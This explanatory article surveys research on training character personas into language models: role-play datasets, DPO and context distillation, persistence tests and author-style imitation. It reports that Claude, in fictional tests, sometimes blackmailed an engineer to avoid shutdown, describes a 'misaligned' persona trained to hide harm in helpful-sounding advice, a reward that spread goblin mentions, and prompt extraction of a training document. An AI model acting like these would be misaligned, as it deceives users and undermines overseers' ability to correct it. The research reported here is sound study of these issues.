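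A model is most likely to learn to use a character description when the same question has different right answers for different characters. RoleLLM's data were designed this way, with every character answering from the same pool of ordinary questions. When one question asks for the length of a list of three fruits, Hannibal Lecter begins with "Three, my dear" and goes on to admire the selection. Another character's reply would also give the number three, but without the "my dear", and only the description indicates which style is right.

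The description also contains a name, so with only 80 or 100 characters, the model can learn that Lecter says "my dear" and ignore the rest of the description. This would work on the training characters but fail on Marta. Training on twenty thousand characters makes this shortcut much harder, which is probably the best argument for a dataset as large as OpenCharacter's.

The description should also match the reply. If it mentions a fear of horses and no horse ever comes up, the model learns that it can ignore part of the description. The Kuaishou team checked every item of a profile against the whole dialogue and deleted those that no reply reflected. In tests on characters from the novel's world, this filter raised consistency with the profile from 89.2 to 90.9 out of 100 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 86.5 to 86.8 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The idea is sensible, but these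 results don't show that it works, because the standard deviations across five runs ranged from about 1.5 to 4 points and both models scored lower on consistency of memory with the filter.

### RoleLLM and its ten unfamiliar characters

RoleLLM was an early test of both prompting and training. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to help pick 100 characters with distinctive ways of speaking, 95 from English scripts and 5 from Chinese ones. Each character has a short description and a few catchphrases. Sherlock Holmes's description covers his wit, his trouble with people, his friendship with Watson and his enemy Moriarty, and ends with the catchphrase "Elementary, my dear Watson."

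The training data have two parts. For the larger one, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer about 3,000 ordinary questions in character, which gave 147,609 samples. The prompt included the description and five retrieved exchanges as chat turns. The other 20,484 samples are questions and answers about the characters' lives, written by GPT-3.5. They are what remained after the researchers discarded the 30% in which GPT-3.5 had least confidence, and then about two thirds of the rest as near-duplicates. Annotators who checked a sample of the final data judged that 77% of replies correctly captured the character's style, personality and knowledge, so the model learned from a fair number of flawed examples.

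The researchers then trained LLaMA 7B on the English part for five passes, with a LoRA adapter of inner dimension 8. At that point LLaMA was a base model with no training as an assistant. To score its replies they used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that a reply and a reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $k$ words, the usual form of the score is

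$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad P=\frac{k}{\text{words in reply}},\qquad R=\frac{k}{\text{words in reference}}$$

The researchers report word overlap with a reference reply on a scale of 0 to 100. If the reference is "Lamp stays lit tonight", the reply "Lamp stays dark tonight" scores 75 because it shares three of its four words, while "The light will not go out" scores 0. A reply with the wrong decision can therefore outscore one with the right decision, but across thousands of replies the scores roughly indicate whether a model uses the expected words.

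The style score compares a reply with GPT-4's in-character answers to ordinary questions, and the knowledge score compares it with GPT-3.5's answers about the character's life. The averages also include a score for overlap with plain, correct answers. Wang and colleagues tested new questions for characters in the training data. They also trained on 80 characters and tested on 10 others.

| Model | Style, seen characters | Knowledge, seen characters | Style, held-out characters | Knowledge, held-out characters |
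| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B, untrained | 12.9 | 25.5 | 13.2 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca 7B, a LLaMA trained on ordinary instructions | 24.2 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA 7B, trained on role data | 32.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 57.6 | 32.3 | 60.2 | 29.9 |

For the ten held-out characters, training more than tripled the style score but didn't change the knowledge score, probably because the descriptions contain so little. A model that has learned to turn a description into a way of talking needs only a few lines about a person and a catchphrase. But it can't answer a question about what happened in the third act from those lines, and training on other characters' lives doesn't help. A model trained like this could speak as Marta from her description alone, but it couldn't name the lost ship unless the name was in the prompt.

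Part of the rise from 13.2 to 41.3 comes from learning to answer questions at all, which the base model could hardly do. Alpaca, which was not trained on the role data, reached 23.2, so the role data probably account for closer to 18 points than 28. Oddly, the trained model also scored higher on style for characters that were not in its training data (41.3) than for those that were (32.9). The test for the training characters used new questions, but the test for new characters may have reused training questions. If so, the model had already been trained to answer many of those questions in the role of other characters.

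The rise in knowledge score from 25.5 to 38.1 for seen characters is also less impressive than it looks, because many of the test questions closely resembled questions the model had trained on. The researchers had removed near-duplicate questions from the training data and used them as the test. When a character had more than 50 of these, they picked the least similar ones, but the test still measures recall of familiar questions more than full knowledge of a character's life.

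The result for held-out characters is also less certain than the table suggests. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report a held-out knowledge score of 35.0 for the trained model, against 28.1 for a version trained without the questions about characters' lives. Their main results give the trained model 25.7, and they don't explain the difference. If 35.0 is right, training on those questions did help with held-out characters, perhaps because it taught the model how GPT-3.5 words such answers, which would raise the ROUGE-L score even when the facts were wrong.

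The two kinds of data seem to teach different things. A model trained only on GPT-4's in-character answers scored 35.7 on style and 21.4 on knowledge for seen characters, which is below the untrained model's knowledge score. A model trained only on the questions about characters' lives scored 25.1 on style and 28.2 on knowledge. Only the mixture did well on both. The balance between Chinese and English characters also matters. A Chinese model averaged 45.7 on its five Chinese characters. Its average fell to 37.2 when the researchers added all 95 English characters to the training data, but only to 43.9 when they added five. They think so much English diluted the Chinese characters' distinctive, old-fashioned language.

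### GPT-4 as competitor and answer key

Prompted GPT-4 averaged 47.7 on word overlap for seen characters, against 36.2 for the small trained LLaMA. This comparison favours GPT-4 because it also wrote the style references. For each character and ordinary question, Wang and colleagues collected six replies from the prompted GPT-4 system. They used five as candidate references and the sixth as GPT-4's own entry in the test. GPT-4's style score of 57.6 is therefore roughly a measure of how closely its replies match each other. Another model could play the character just as well in different words and still score much lower.

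The knowledge score has the opposite bias. GPT-3.5 wrote the references, and the trained model had learned from thousands of GPT-3.5's answers. Its lead over GPT-4 on this score (38.1 to 32.3) may partly come from sounding like GPT-3.5.

Direct comparisons reversed the overall ranking. A GPT-4 judge shown a reply from each model preferred the trained model to the prompted GPT-4 in 55.8% of cases for seen characters and 64.5% for held-out ones. Three graduate students preferred it in 52.0% and 56.1% of cases, respectively. The human margins are small, and the examples in the RoleLLM paper suggest that the judges may have rewarded lively writing. When asked whether four weights run from heaviest to lightest, GPT-4 as Jack Sparrow says yes in one line of pirate speech. The trained model gives a long, lively answer that starts with yes and then becomes muddled. But when asked about Sparrow's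 most prized possession, GPT-4 picks his compass, while the trained model picks his ship, the *Black Pearl*, which is the answer the researchers consider correct.

None of these comparisons isolates the difference between training and prompting, because GPT-4 is also a different and much larger model. The closest RoleLLM comes to a fair test is comparing the trained LLaMA with Alpaca, which started from the same model. The trained LLaMA averaged 36.2 and Alpaca 28.8, so role data clearly helped a 7-billion-weight model of that time.

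*RoleCraft-GLM* (Tao, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same scores to 28 Chinese characters who are everyday people, not celebrities. GPT-4 again scored higher than the trained model on style (52.6 to 51.5) and lower on knowledge (29.7 to 35.7). But GPT-4 also generated question-and-answer pairs for this project, so the result is more a repeat of RoleLLM's method than a test of it. *RoleCDE* (2026) shows a further limit of the scores. Training two models on characters' decisions brought the models' decisions closer to the role but hardly changed their word-overlap scores on RoleLLM's data.

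### Results on newer models

Later work supports the view that style is easier to teach than knowledge. In Ditto, Lu and colleagues had Qwen models of four sizes write training dialogues, then trained every size on every set. To measure style, GPT-4 Turbo read a dialogue and picked the speaker from four candidates. The trained models always did better on this test than the model that wrote their data, even when that model was weaker. They always did worse on knowledge than the model that wrote their data, which had been given the character's profile. Small models scored only slightly higher on knowledge when a large model had written their data than when a small one had. A 72-billion-weight model trained on the smallest model's dialogues scored about as well on knowledge as a 7-billion-weight model trained on its own.

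One of Ditto's results seems to contradict RoleLLM. On 100 characters absent from training, the largest model's knowledge score rose from 4.9 to 6.6 out of 10. But these characters, like the training ones, came from Wikipedia, which was probably in the model's pretraining data. Ditto trained the model to use information it already had. Ditto also started from a version of Qwen with its role-play training removed, so an ordinary chat model would probably gain less. Li and colleagues test generalization on base models because a chat model's post-training may have included any amount of role-play data.

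When a character appears nowhere in a model's training data, the model has to get its knowledge of the character from the prompt, and current models do this well. Jun and colleagues tested models with profiles that averaged 550 words or more, and invented characters scored within 0.07 points of known ones in interviews. In longer scenes, invented characters scored slightly higher, though the difference was significant for only one model. RoleLLM's low knowledge scores for unfamiliar characters may therefore be due as much to its short descriptions as to its training.

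Developers who want knowledge in the weights may need to train more than a small adapter. When the Kuaishou team trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen3 8B, the model easily learned the dialogue format and how to follow a profile, but it learned hardly anything about the world of the novel. Training all the weights raised its score on that world from 1.9 to 38.1 out of 100. RoleLLM's adapter did pick up some knowledge, but its test questions were so close to the training ones that this isn't strong evidence against Kuaishou's finding.

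The biggest change since RoleLLM is in the model that training starts from. LLaMA 7B could barely answer a question, while a current chat model plays a described character fairly well without further training, so there is less to gain. In *OpenCharacter*, a Llama 3 model of 8 billion weights scored 4.52 out of 5 after training on the invented characters. The ordinary chat version of the same model scored 4.45 when prompted, and the 70-billion-weight teacher scored 4.58. The score for the character's habits of speech went up but the score for consistency with the persona did not, much as in RoleLLM. Kuaishou's results on general characters from outside the novel are similar. Supervised fine-tuning raised consistency from 85.3 to 86.2 for the 8-billion-weight model, and from 75.3 to 80.1 for the 4-billion-weight one, which had more room to improve.

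Xu and colleagues found that methods using supervised fine-tuning harmed generalization on Qwen2.5 7B, and they preferred reinforcement learning. *PersonaArena* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3 8B, which beat GPT-4.1 on three measures in scenarios with unseen personas after training on only 1,228 examples. DPO on 665 pairs of replies improved its score by another 5%. The two results may be compatible, because the training examples in *PersonaArena* came from the same simulator as the test. Fine-tuning may generalize to new characters in familiar kinds of situations but have trouble when the situations are new too.

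Training can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the role. *RoleCDE* found only small changes in reasoning and mathematics after fine-tuning, but Kuaishou's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 24.8 to 12.5 on a test of using software tools, which game characters need to affect the game. The model still made single simple calls almost as well as before (71.9% against 75.8%), but its success at making several calls at once fell from 93% to 0.5%. It also mostly lost the ability to recognise when no tool was suitable.

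The team fixed this by using the role-trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy wrote its own replies, and the team used the teacher's probabilities for each token to correct it. A first round brought the tool-use score back to 24.8 and transferred the style of the dialogues, but the score on the novel's world was only 9.5. A second round, with stronger corrections and only examples about that world, raised that score to 32.9 and left tool use intact.

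## Training one character into the weights

A model trained on many characters still needs a description of the one it should play. A developer who wants only Marta, or a company that wants one personality for its assistant, can train that character into the weights, so the model shows it even with an empty prompt. Companies have done this with their own assistants since at least 2024 but have published little about how. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open implementation, with code, data and models, in *Open Character Training*, which is unrelated to the OpenCharacter dataset. They trained 11 characters into each of three small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

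All 11 characters are AI assistants. Most differ from the default in manner, such as the sarcastic, poetic and remorseful ones. Three differ more in their values: "flourishing" tells hard truths for humanity's good, "loving" cares for all living beings, and "misaligned" hides harm in advice that sounds helpful. None is a person with a past or limits on what they could know. The project therefore tests whether training can replace the default assistant's personality, which is easier than turning the model into a human character such as a lighthouse keeper from 1893.

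### About ten statements

The researchers first write a constitution by hand, a list of about ten statements in the character's voice. The humorous assistant's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Marta's might include "I trust my own eyes over any telegram." Maiya and colleagues revised the lists after seeing how early models turned out.

The wording of these statements matters. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained four newer models, with 9 to 31 billion weights, to be moderately cautious with money and other resources. The intended character takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. They wrote 12 constitutions for this character. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures starting with "Whenever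 a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples usually made the result worse.

This seems to conflict with Konnelly and colleagues' finding that checkable rules work better than adjectives in a prompt, but they measured habits of speech, while Dhoot and colleagues measured choices. Rules may suit a character's voice and statements of identity may suit its values, though nobody has tested the two side by side.

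### From a prompt to pairs of replies

Maiya and colleagues call their first round of training distillation. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a user's message in character. The student, which is the model they want to train, answers the same message with no such prompt. The teacher's reply becomes the preferred one of a pair and the student's becomes the rejected one. For Marta, a pair might look like this:

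| Part of the pair | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Visitor's message | Do you get lonely out here? |
| Preferred reply, from the prompted teacher | Gulls talk enough. |
| Rejected reply, from the unprompted student | As an AI, I don't experience loneliness, but I'm always happy to chat! |

Some of the messages come from LIMA, a general collection of instructions. The researchers wrote others to elicit the behaviour described in each statement of the constitution, then used a larger Llama model to extend the list. To get the teacher into character, they told it that it was a new AI system and started its private reasoning with a sentence about matching the reply to its traits. They then deleted the system prompt and the reasoning from the saved data. Training makes the student more likely to give the in-character reply when its input is only the message, with no description of the character.

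Training on the pairs uses DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from people's preferences. It is easiest to read in two steps. Each reply $y$ to a message $x$ gets a score,

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the loss for a pair compares the two scores:

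$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The fraction gives how many times more probable the reply has become since the start of training. Maiya and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues interpret $\sigma$ of the difference in scores as the probability that a person would prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$. In character training, no person compares the replies, and the teacher's reply always counts as better, even when it is poor.

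At the start of training, neither reply has changed in probability, so both scores are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. Suppose training makes "Gulls talk enough" 8 times more probable and halves the probability of the assistant's reply. The difference in scores is then $0.1\times(\log 8-\log 0.5)\approx 0.28$, its sigmoid is $\sigma(0.28)\approx 0.57$, and the loss falls to $-\log 0.57\approx 0.56$.

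| Preferred reply's probability | Rejected reply's probability | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| unchanged | unchanged | 0.69 |
| 8 times higher | half | 0.56 |
| half | 1/32 | 0.56 |

In the last row, Marta's line has become less likely, yet the loss is the same as in the row above. Maiya and colleagues add a small term that rewards the probability of the preferred reply. They say this improves generalization, but it also helps keep the preferred reply from becoming less likely. They also penalize the model at each token for drifting from the original model.

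$\beta$ determines how much the loss falls for a given change in the model. With $\beta=1$, the same changes would bring the loss down to 0.06, leaving little to gain from further training. With $\beta=0.1$, training keeps pushing the model away from its starting point. The push from each pair weakens as the model learns it, because the loss gives most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause a model to degenerate.

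One weakness of these pairs is that the two replies come from different models, so they differ in more than character. They also differ in things like favourite phrases and typical length, and DPO doesn't separate these differences from the ones the developer cares about. A student trained on Marta's pairs might learn some of GLM's habits along with hers.

### Context distillation

The distillation stage moves the effect of a prompt into the weights, which is an older idea. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ran the early Anthropic experiment that made an assistant out of a base model by showing it fourteen sample conversations. Those conversations came to 4,600 words and filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens that the model could read at once. To free that space, the researchers trained the model to behave without the prompt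 as it had behaved with it, and called this context distillation. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes out the loss, which in the notation used here is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(y\mid c,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Suppose the model starts Marta's reply with "Fog" 80% of the time and "I" 20% when it has her prompt, but with "Fog" 10% of the time and "I" 90% when it doesn't. The divergence is $0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.1}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.9}\approx 1.36$. Training lowers it by moving the unprompted probabilities towards the prompted ones.

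*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic did this. The team put the assistant prompt in front of ordinary text, half of it from pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ran a model with 52 billion weights on this text and stored its 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt. Askell and colleagues report that distilling the prompt had more beneficial effects than fine-tuning on its text.

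Context distillation can train the student on the teacher's stored probabilities, which carry more information than a finished reply. They can show that "Fog" was likely and "Mist" almost as likely, while a DPO pair only shows which reply was preferred. The method also avoids mixing in another model's habits, at least as *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes it, because the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in the prompt they see.

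Dhoot and colleagues went back to this arrangement for their cautious character. The student writes its own replies, and a frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, supplies the probabilities used to correct each token. The Kuaishou team repaired its model's tool use in a similar way. All four models played the character about equally well when prompted. After training, the two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted teachers on average, while the two Qwen models improved much less. A model that plays a character well when prompted may therefore not learn it easily through training. A short trial can also mislead, because the Gemma models hardly changed over roughly the first two million tokens and then improved sharply.

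Training didn't always produce the character described in the constitution. On questions where the intended character would be nearly indifferent, the larger Gemma student answered without calculating and was too cautious every time, although the constitution described the character as "risk-averse, not timid". Training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. The same kind of thing could happen to Marta if training turned distrust of the telegraph into distrust of everything.

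### The model describes itself

After distillation, Maiya and colleagues had each model write more training data about its own character, a stage they call introspection. With the constitution back in the system prompt, the model answered ten requests 1,000 times each, including requests for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, a diary entry and a letter to an earlier version of itself. The model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In half of these, the prompt let the two copies talk about anything, and in the other half it invited them to reflect on who they were. Shorter conversations were less creative, and longer ones often became too esoteric to follow.

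The researchers then trained the model on all 12,000 texts with supervised fine-tuning. They removed the system prompt from the self-descriptions but kept a short one for the conversations, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat every user as another copy of itself. Both stages used LoRA adapters, with about 6 million tokens of pairs and 8 million tokens of introspection per character.

Introspection, the stage after distillation, is meant to fill in details of the character that ten statements leave out. The nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". When asked for a haiku, the original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after distillation, but after introspection it wrote "My thoughts are popcorn".

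For a character like Marta, the method risks reinforcing contradictions. One diary entry might give her a brother lost at sea, and another might make her an only child. Training would strengthen both claims, because the method doesn't check the texts against each other or against her description. A developer would have to filter the texts first.

It is also unclear why introspection helps. The full method used more than twice as many tokens as distillation alone, and the study did not compare it with training on an equal amount of ordinary in-character dialogue, so the benefit may come from self-description itself or simply from more training. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism needs further study, for instance by changing the amount, variety or source of the texts.

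### Telling the model to stop

To test whether the characters persisted when the models were told to drop them, the researchers first had each model answer 500 user messages that were not in its training data. Each model then answered the same messages eight more times, each time with a different instruction at the end of the message, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier, trained on replies without these instructions, predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. A character counted as persisting if the classifier could still identify it.

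The test compared four methods: a system prompt containing the constitution, steering (which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations), distillation alone, and distillation followed by introspection. Prompted models broke character most easily and often reverted to the default assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and those with both stages did better than those with distillation alone.

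In a further test, the original model wrote the first reply as the default assistant, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued the conversation. This test measures the classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of a character's replies that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among 11 characters would give about 0.09.

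| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The gain is large for all three models. With distillation alone, the model more often went back to the assistant's tone from the first reply. But this test covers only one follow-up and leaves out prompted models, so it is stronger evidence for adding introspection than for choosing training over prompting.

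The eight instructions are also not equally hard for both methods. One tells the model to ignore earlier instructions about style and respond as it normally would. A model prompted to be sarcastic should then drop the sarcasm, but a model trained to be sarcastic can obey and still pass, because sarcasm is how it normally responds. The researchers set out to show this difference, since they wanted the character to replace the default, but it means the prompted models lost points for following instructions.

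Other instructions simply ask the model to change its manner. One asks for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and another tells the model to try very hard to be neutral. A model that stays sarcastic after such a request is ignoring its user, but the test counts this as success. Persistence is useful when someone is trying to talk a company's assistant out of its values, but harmful when a person in distress wants the role-play to end. Marta's role prompt had a line for such cases. A developer who trains her into the weights would have to include examples of her stopping when asked, or have the software detach her adapter, and would need a separate test that this works.

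### Coherence, preferences and lost abilities

A model can stay in character by exaggerating the character's traits. To check for this, Maiya and colleagues showed an LLM judge two replies to the same message and asked which was more coherent, given the intended traits. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. The table shows how often the judge chose the fully trained model's reply, with standard errors.

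| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| Steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| Distillation alone | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

Gemma's result against prompting is only about one standard error above an even split. The researchers had the impression that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two models when prompted, so training had less to correct. If that is right, the advantage of training depends on how badly a model overacts when prompted, and a large current model might gain little. All three models here have 8 billion weights or fewer, so the study can't show whether this holds for larger ones.

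The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the preferred replies, so it may well favour students that learned to write like it. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges could introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and other judges.

GLM also judged a test of which traits the models choose. Each model received a system prompt with two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructions to adopt one without revealing which. GLM then guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 replies per model, the researchers calculated a rating for each of about 150 traits, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. This method doesn't rely on a model's description of its own personality, which is a poor guide to how it comes across.

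Training raised the traits in the constitution and lowered opposing ones that the constitution never mentioned. For example, the flourishing and loving characters both became less arrogant, and the flourishing one also became less sycophantic. The three models also ranked the traits more similarly, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. This may be partly because they had the same teacher.

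Training can change a character's manner a great deal without changing its decisions. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama declined, and so did the sarcastic, casual and poetic versions, each in its own style. This is reassuring for an assistant, but it leaves open whether a model trained to play Marta would keep the lamp lit when a telegram told her to put it out.

Finally, the researchers ran five standard tests on three of the characters to check whether training had damaged the models' general abilities. The tests included MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

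| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned character substantially lowered benchmark scores. Its two largest drops were Qwen's on TruthfulQA, from 54.7 to 35.6, and Llama's on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, from 59.2 to 41.9. These losses may be part of the role, since the constitution tells that character to give plausible but misleading information, much as a model that played Marta perfectly would fail most of MMLU.

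The conclusion is a little too favourable for the other two characters. With each of them, Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Its score also rose by more than 10 points with each on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to and has no obvious connection with being loving. Training evidently changed more in Qwen than its personality. None of the five tests involves programming, creative writing or acting on a user's behalf, such as handling email. Dhoot and colleagues' larger models changed less, and their average MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original.

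### How companies train their own assistants

The open method follows a method Anthropic outlined in *Claude's Character* (2024). Claude 3 was the company's first model with character training. Claude wrote user messages relevant to a list of traits, wrote several replies to each message, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings and used it to score replies in further training. People chose the traits and checked the effect of each one, but did not write or rate any replies.

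In late 2025, Claude models began to mention a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced. Lambert, who also worked on *Open Character Training*, says that someone extracted long passages of it from a model and that Anthropic then confirmed it had trained models on the document. The company published a new constitution in January 2026. Anthropic says that earlier versions listed separate principles, while this one explains the reasons for them, in the hope that Claude will apply them sensibly in unforeseen situations. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations, replies and rankings for training later models. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company warns that the model's behaviour may not always match the document.

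*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. It addresses a failure in which Claude, placed in a fictional company, would sometimes do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations lowered this only to 15%. The researchers then regenerated the examples with an extra system prompt about honesty, openness and respect for rules, and deleted that prompt before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%. The open method uses the same technique, but with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers think the new examples worked better because the replies contained more reasoning about values.

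Training examples can be documents as well as chat replies. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, before any chat training. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The model learned facts about Claude better from documents than from chats with the same content. A developer could try this with Marta by adding newspaper reports and stories about her to the examples of her speech.

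The model's answers still don't fully match the character's. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and it says the tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Lambert contrasts it with Anthropic's first constitution, whose principles Anthropic used in training. A spec states the intended result, so outsiders can compare the model with it. But he points out that a spec is only as good as the effort a company puts into following it, and outsiders can't see that effort.

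OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how habits trained into one character can spread to a model's other replies. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which was a system prompt asking for playful language. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve how the model played it, and the reward turned out to favour replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion in replies without it. Some of the model's own replies were then used in later fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit.

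OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it tended to mention goblins although it never had a Nerdy setting. The company added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool to counter this.

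## Imitating a writer's style from samples

Character training starts from statements about what a character is like, but sometimes a developer has only things the person wrote. Suppose Marta had left nineteen years of logbooks. A developer could put a few pages in the prompt, or train a model on all of them, without describing her style.

### What style is, and how to measure it

After a foggy night, Marta might write "Fog till four. Brig close in. Lamp held." A chat model recording the same night might write "A dense fog lingered until four, and a brig drifted perilously close, but the lamp burned on, a steady beacon in the dark." Both entries contain the same facts, but the model uses grander words and longer sentences, keeps the verbs Marta drops, and adds a comment she would leave out.

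Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, give a formal version of this. An author $a$ has a distribution $C_a$ over things to write about, and a distribution $S_a(t\mid c)$ over the texts $t$ that might express a given content $c$. Style is $S_a$. But the author's collected writing shows only the two combined, which for a finite list of contents is

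$$T_a(t)=\sum_c C_a(c)\,S_a(t\mid c)$$

Marta's logbooks contain her clipped sentences and also a great deal of fog. A model trained on them could learn to write about fog.

Authorship classifiers have the same problem, because they may recognise an author by subject. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used several automatic tests. One model guesses which of 50 to 150 authors wrote a text, and another guesses whether two texts have the same author. A third test measures how far a text's vocabulary and syntax are from the author's usual values. These tests improve on RoleLLM's style score, which only counted words shared with GPT-4's imitation. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on the abstracts of 203 computer scientists. It named the right author for 53.2% of real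 abstracts, and for 31.0% of abstracts that a model had written from an outline of the same paper without knowing the author. Random guessing would score 0.5%, so a model can score far above chance by covering the same subject, without imitating the author's style.

It is difficult to measure style separately from topic. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) mentions a study in which many features that should have been independent of topic correlated with it. Human readers can avoid this problem by comparing two imitations with the same content.

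### Prompted and fine-tuned imitations of novelists

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares trained writers with prompted language models at imitating well-known authors. Twenty-eight writers from leading US MFA programmes in creative writing imitated 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style written by literature PhD students, and a detailed summary of a real passage whose content the imitation had to cover. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt.

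For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summary back into the excerpt. Since the summary supplies the content, training can focus on how the author expresses it, $S_a(t\mid c)$. The researchers left the passages requested in the study out of the training data.

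The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of excerpts without knowing which came from a model. No writer judged their own excerpt. For style, both groups also saw the author's real passage and chose the closer imitation. For quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. Together they made 10,920 judgments. The table shows how often they chose the model's excerpt, with the odds ratio in brackets.

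| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MFA writers, style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| MFA writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The odds ratios make the differences look larger than they are. Each one divides the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the human, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. A 74% win rate gives odds of about 2.85 to 1, and 2.85 squared is about 8.1. The percentages for prompted models follow from the odds ratios in the same way. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of prompted cases and the model's in 62% of fine-tuned ones. If those figures count the majority verdict of three readers, they are about what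 the quality results here would give.

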